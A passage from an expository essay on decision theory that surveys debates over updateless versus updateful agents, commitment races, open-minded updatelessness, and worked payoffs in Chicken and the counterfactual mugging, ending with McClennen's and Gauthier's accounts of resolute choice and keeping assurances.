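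Soto reviews several attempts to get around this trade-off. Functional decision theory, a relative of UDT in which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output, needs a prior about how such procedures affect one another. It doesn't specify when to stop improving that prior, so an agent that follows it can still rush into a bad commitment. Diffractor, who helped develop the bargaining idea, has results suggesting that updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run. These results assume that little of the information in the environment is harmful to learn. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann prefers to drop talk of counterfactuals and be completely updateful. Soto and Demski built a framework in which an agent keeps learning mathematics, but found that it left open what the agent should update on.

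This parameter has more than one dimension. If one agent updates on coin flips but not on digits of π, and another does the reverse, neither is more updateless than the other. Complete updatelessness and complete updatefulness are the extremes of a large family of theories, and Soto thinks philosophers have no objective measure for choosing among them.

He places open-minded updatelessness in this family. In his view, it leaves the trade-off in place and is a way to explore which partial commitments look beneficial given what people currently know about game theory. He adds that others think it might achieve more.

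### Does an updateless agent ever need to avoid information?

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that agents who are afraid to learn did not sound updateless to him. An updateless agent already responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so he saw no reason for it to avoid news. The only exception he allowed was when another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something, and he thought the punisher would have to lose by doing so.

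Soto agreed, and admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents for lay readers. An updateless agent can look at anything, but it has to choose in advance whether and how its later actions will depend on what it sees. More dependence lets it respond well in some situations and exposes it to exploitation in others. The agent chooses the best balance according to its prior, so agents with different priors will choose differently. Two of them may then adopt policies that clash, like the AI systems that held to rival standards of fairness and punished each other.

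The disagreement is therefore less about information than about how good the priors of powerful agents will be. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to find a way to reach agreements that waste nothing. Soto points out that some tasks get harder as agents get cleverer. An AI that improves at Go finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, since cleverer agents will find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to trick one another for a larger share. Someone who expects cooperation to improve faster needs a separate argument for that. Soto thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, and also a less than 50 per cent chance that they will be able to bargain easily without falling into commitment races.

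Another reader preferred an agent that is updateless about what it observes but updateful about what it calculates, which is close to Kosoy's position. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so the race to commit before thinking would stop. It would lose money in muggings that depend on digits of π, but the reader accepted this loss, doubting that such muggings are common. Soto replied that this works well only if other agents do the same. If Alice works out that her rival is bound to dare, she will swerve. A rival that doesn't let such calculations change its choice will beat her every time, so each agent has a motive to be the one that ignores them.

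Soto also asks whether competition would favour updateless agents. He compares them to gamblers who stake everything on the bet with the highest expected value. Such gamblers tend to go broke sooner than those who follow the Kelly rule, which limits the size of each stake. In Chicken with 2 per cent crazy predictors, always daring loses 0.2 a game on average and always swerving when dared loses 1. But over 50 games, a driver who always dares has a 64 per cent chance of at least one crash. If a crash puts a driver out of the game for good, most of the remaining drivers will be ones who swerve. Soto also notes that updateful agents may lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, and he does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

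### Does open-mindedness allow for its own harms?

Clifton replied to Soto's description of open-minded updatelessness by distinguishing two situations. In the first, the agent knows of a specific way that staying open-minded could harm it, such as other agents punishing it for doing so. If that possibility has enough weight, the theory itself can recommend that the agent stop being open-minded. Clifton therefore partly agrees with Soto but does not think this counts against the theory as a standard for judging policies. In the second, the agent knows of no specific harm. Believing that open-mindedness is worse on balance would then be arbitrary, so it seems reasonable to stay open-minded.

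Suppose Alice's prior for the crazy type is 0.02, so she answers a dare by daring. Before the game, she learns that half of normal predictors can't work out her prior and dare against anyone who might still revise. If she stays open-minded, she crashes with these predictors and the crazy ones, and expects to lose about 5.1. If she publicly fixes her policy, she expects to lose 0.2. An open-minded Alice compares these two options from time 0, as she would any others, and fixes her policy.

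Clifton's reply is convincing about what the standard recommends, but it does less to answer Soto's worry about agents that have to act before they know what could harm them. An open-minded agent that has never thought of such predictors is in Clifton's second situation until it meets one, and by then it has crashed. A closed-minded agent would have escaped that crash only by luck, and it would be equally unprepared for the harms of closed-mindedness, such as meeting a counterpart that demands more from anyone it knows will accept. So an agent without specific evidence may have no better course than open-mindedness, as Clifton argues, even if open-mindedness gives it no guarantee, as Soto argues.

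One reader of Macé and colleagues was more sceptical, and thought the proposal presupposed solutions to problems that researchers still find very confusing. The reader thought researchers should work on those problems first because so much depends on the answers. Macé and colleagues set aside the question of how to treat uncertainty about logic.

### Can repetition give some of each?

Soto raised the matter again in the comments on Demski's defence of open-mindedness. Demski had suggested that an AI should be updateful about which beliefs its makers endorse. Soto asked why we should expect this kind of updating to be safe, since other agents could punish it just as they could punish any other kind. Demski answered that he was comfortable assuming they wouldn't, if this gave clean results and the resulting theory still behaved "somewhat sanely" when the assumption failed.

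Demski also thought that an agent could have some of both gains. In the repeated mugging, it could pay a finite number of times, or a fraction of the time, and get some of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Soto called this misleading. If you have five cakes, you can eat some and keep the others, but you can't both eat and keep any one of them. Likewise, an agent that faces five identical decisions can be updateful in some and updateless in others, but in each it still has to give up one advantage to get the other. Demski replied that this was compatible with his view, which was mainly about repeated situations. He added that an agent can even divide a single decision by choosing at random, though he considered this a quibble.

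Slicing can matter more than that, though not in every case. Suppose an agent in a single counterfactual mugging pays with a probability of one half, and the predictor rewards it in proportion. It loses $50 on average on heads and gains $500 on tails. Mixing halves both the cost and the benefit, so Soto is right that the trade-off is as sharp as before.

In Chicken, Alice can improve the trade-off by randomizing. If she always dares back, she does 9 worse against the crazy type than if she swerved. If she dares back just over one time in ten, she does only about 0.9 worse. Under the conditions given earlier, this deters normal predictors just as well, because they give way completely once the risk of a crash passes a threshold. The trade-off remains, since she still sometimes crashes after learning that she faces a crazy predictor, but it need not be all or nothing even in a single decision.

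Soto concluded that theorists should give up on a general solution and use messier, less formal methods to study the particular priors and environments that humans and their AIs will have. For example, he thinks that if a young AI is about to make a naive commitment, people could teach it some facts that they are already fairly sure are safe to know. Demski wanted to keep looking for general results under simplifying assumptions and to make those assumptions more realistic over time. He compared this to Newton's theory of gravity, which in practice makes much the same predictions as general relativity.

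### How far ahead does the counterpart see?

In Macé and colleagues' game, the normal predictor foresees everything Alice will do, including what she will do after she thinks of the crazy type. This assumption is why her open-mindedness leaves her worse off. The figures below use their payoffs but relax the assumption.

Alice can keep the benefits of both commitment and learning if the normal predictor foresees only the plan she has before any revision. It sees that she would always dare, so it swerves, and she gets 0. The crazy type dares anyway, which makes her aware of it, so she revises her plan, swerves and gets −1. If the prior for the crazy type is *p*, her policy is worth −*p*. At *p* = 0.3 that is −0.3, compared with −3 for a closed-minded Alice and −1 for an updateful one.

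If a normal predictor also foresees the revision, it dares, and Alice gets −1 against both types. Let *d* be the chance that a normal predictor foresees the revision. Swerving after the revision then has an expected payoff of −*p* − (1 − *p*)*d*, compared with −10*p* for holding firm, so Alice should swerve if *p* is above *d*/(9 + *d*). This threshold is the familiar 1/10 when *d* is 1 and falls to 1/19 when *d* is one half. When *d* is 0, she should swerve however rare crazy predictors are.

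| Chance that a normal predictor foresees the revision | Best reply to a dare, and its value, at *p* = 0.02 | Best reply to a dare, and its value, at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swerve, −0.02 | Swerve, −0.3 |
| 0.1 | Swerve, −0.12 | Swerve, −0.37 |
| 0.5 | Dare, −0.2 | Swerve, −0.65 |
| 1 | Dare, −0.2 | Swerve, −1 |

Alice gains in the upper rows because she didn't know about the crazy type when the predictor made its forecast. If she had known from the beginning, her original plan would have covered it, and even a predictor that foresees nothing else would have foreseen that. She would then have got −0.2 at *p* = 0.02 and −1 at *p* = 0.3, as in the bottom row. So if Alice expects short-sighted predictors, she has a motive to put off thinking about unusual opponents until the predictors have made their forecasts. This is the motive for avoiding thought that Soto describes.

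How much a predictor can foresee depends partly on what the prediction costs. A reader of Soto's post pointed out that a predictor in the counterfactual mugging would presumably spend only some fraction of the $1,000 prize on simulating the agent. The agent also has an incentive to be expensive to simulate. The reader imagined a driver who decides at the last moment before the crash by running obscure details of her whole life through a scrambling function and reading off the twelfth bit of the result, which nobody else could work out in time.

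But a predictor may not need to simulate Alice. If its payoffs mirror hers, it should dare whenever it is more than 90 per cent sure that she will back down. The driver who relies on the twelfth bit is safe, because a predictor that dares against her expects to lose 5, but an open-minded Alice who always swerves after a revision may not be. A predictor that knows only that 19 in 20 open-minded drivers swerve when dared, and nothing about her as an individual, should dare. The advantage in the upper rows of the table could therefore disappear as open-minded agents become common and others learn how they usually behave, even if no one gets better at simulating them.

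### Earlier philosophers on dropping a plan

Long before anyone proposed UDT, philosophers of planning asked when an agent should stick to a plan. One commenter objected to Soto's claim that CDT and EDT are unstable in the mugging, citing the standard account of *sophisticated choice*. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and makes only plans that it will carry out. It knows that it would refuse on heads, so it never plans to pay and never departs from its plan. Dai replied that, before the toss, such an agent would still rather turn itself into one that pays. Soto explained that by "stable" he meant that an agent following the theory never needs to commit itself.

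Edward McClennen's alternative, from 1990, is *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts a plan and then acts on it. Philosophers describe it in two ways. In one, which resembles closed-minded updatelessness, the agent chooses the plan that seems best at the outset and keeps to it even if it stops seeming best. In the other, the plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it. For example, a dieter could pay a friend to guard the kitchen, but she saves the money if she can simply resolve not to eat. She values that money both now and later, so she has a reason to keep the resolution at both times.

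This second kind of resolute agent would not pay in the counterfactual mugging, because on heads she has no gain to offset the loss.

David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives a more exact test, using the example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each will do better if they harvest together. The one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. He is a poor liar and she is a good judge of sincerity, so she will help him only if he means to help her. If he always does what is best from the present moment on, he can't sincerely promise to help, and he harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that one should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on one's life, including the actions it makes possible. A farmer who would keep his word gets the help, so by this test it is rational for him to keep it.

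Gauthier considers a rule that lets people break any assurance that it was irrational to give. This would excuse someone who promises to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, and forgets that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. But it would also excuse someone who offers $100 for an object whose owner would have taken $50. On realising his mistake, he could take the object and refuse to pay. Nobody who knew this about him would accept his offers, so Gauthier rejects the rule.

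The rejected rule looks much like open-mindedness, which also lets an agent drop a commitment that it should not have made. But only the open-minded agent compares whole policies, including how others would respond to them. Suppose the object is worth $120 to the buyer. If the seller can foresee a refusal to pay, the buyer gets nothing by refusing and gains $20 by paying, so he pays. If the seller can't foresee it, the buyer gets the object for free by refusing. Gauthier's assumption that the seller or the neighbour can tell what the other person will do therefore plays the same role as the predictor's foresight in Chicken.

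By Gauthier's own test, people should honour an assurance if and only if they expect to end up better off by honouring it than if they had never given it. The buyer should pay, because getting an object worth $120 for $100 is better than no deal. The man with the interview should break his promise, because keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

Gauthier's test and open-minded updatelessness can give different results when something unforeseen happens. Suppose the neighbour's help is worth $300 to the farmer and returning it costs him $200. After she has helped, he hurts his back, which he had never considered might happen, and helping her would now cost him $400. Under Gauthier's test he doesn't help her, since he would end up $100 worse off than if he had made no promise. Now suppose the farmer is open-minded, and his neighbour would have foreseen any exception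 and accepted only an unconditional promise. He asks what probability *r* he should have given to such an injury when he made the promise. The promise was worth 100 − 200*r* dollars in expectation, so he helps her at a loss unless *r* is above one half.

Gauthier recognises that people may reasonably change their minds. In a footnote he mentions three causes: finding that they were mistaken about the original situation, finding that the situation in which they have to act differs significantly from what they had reasonably expected, and a change in their values. He thinks his account offers a natural way to assess such changes, but leaves that for another occasion.

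The test is also much less demanding than updatelessness. An agent applying it in the counterfactual mugging refuses on heads, because paying leaves it $100 worse off than if it had never resolved to pay, so it gets nothing on tails. In Chicken it swerves when dared, because it would lose 10 in a crash and would have lost only 1 if it had never resolved to go straight. A normal predictor who knows that Alice applies the test will therefore dare. Gauthier accepts this consequence for plans of this kind. He argues that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to be left worse off than if one had never formed it, and that it is therefore never rational to form such an intention.
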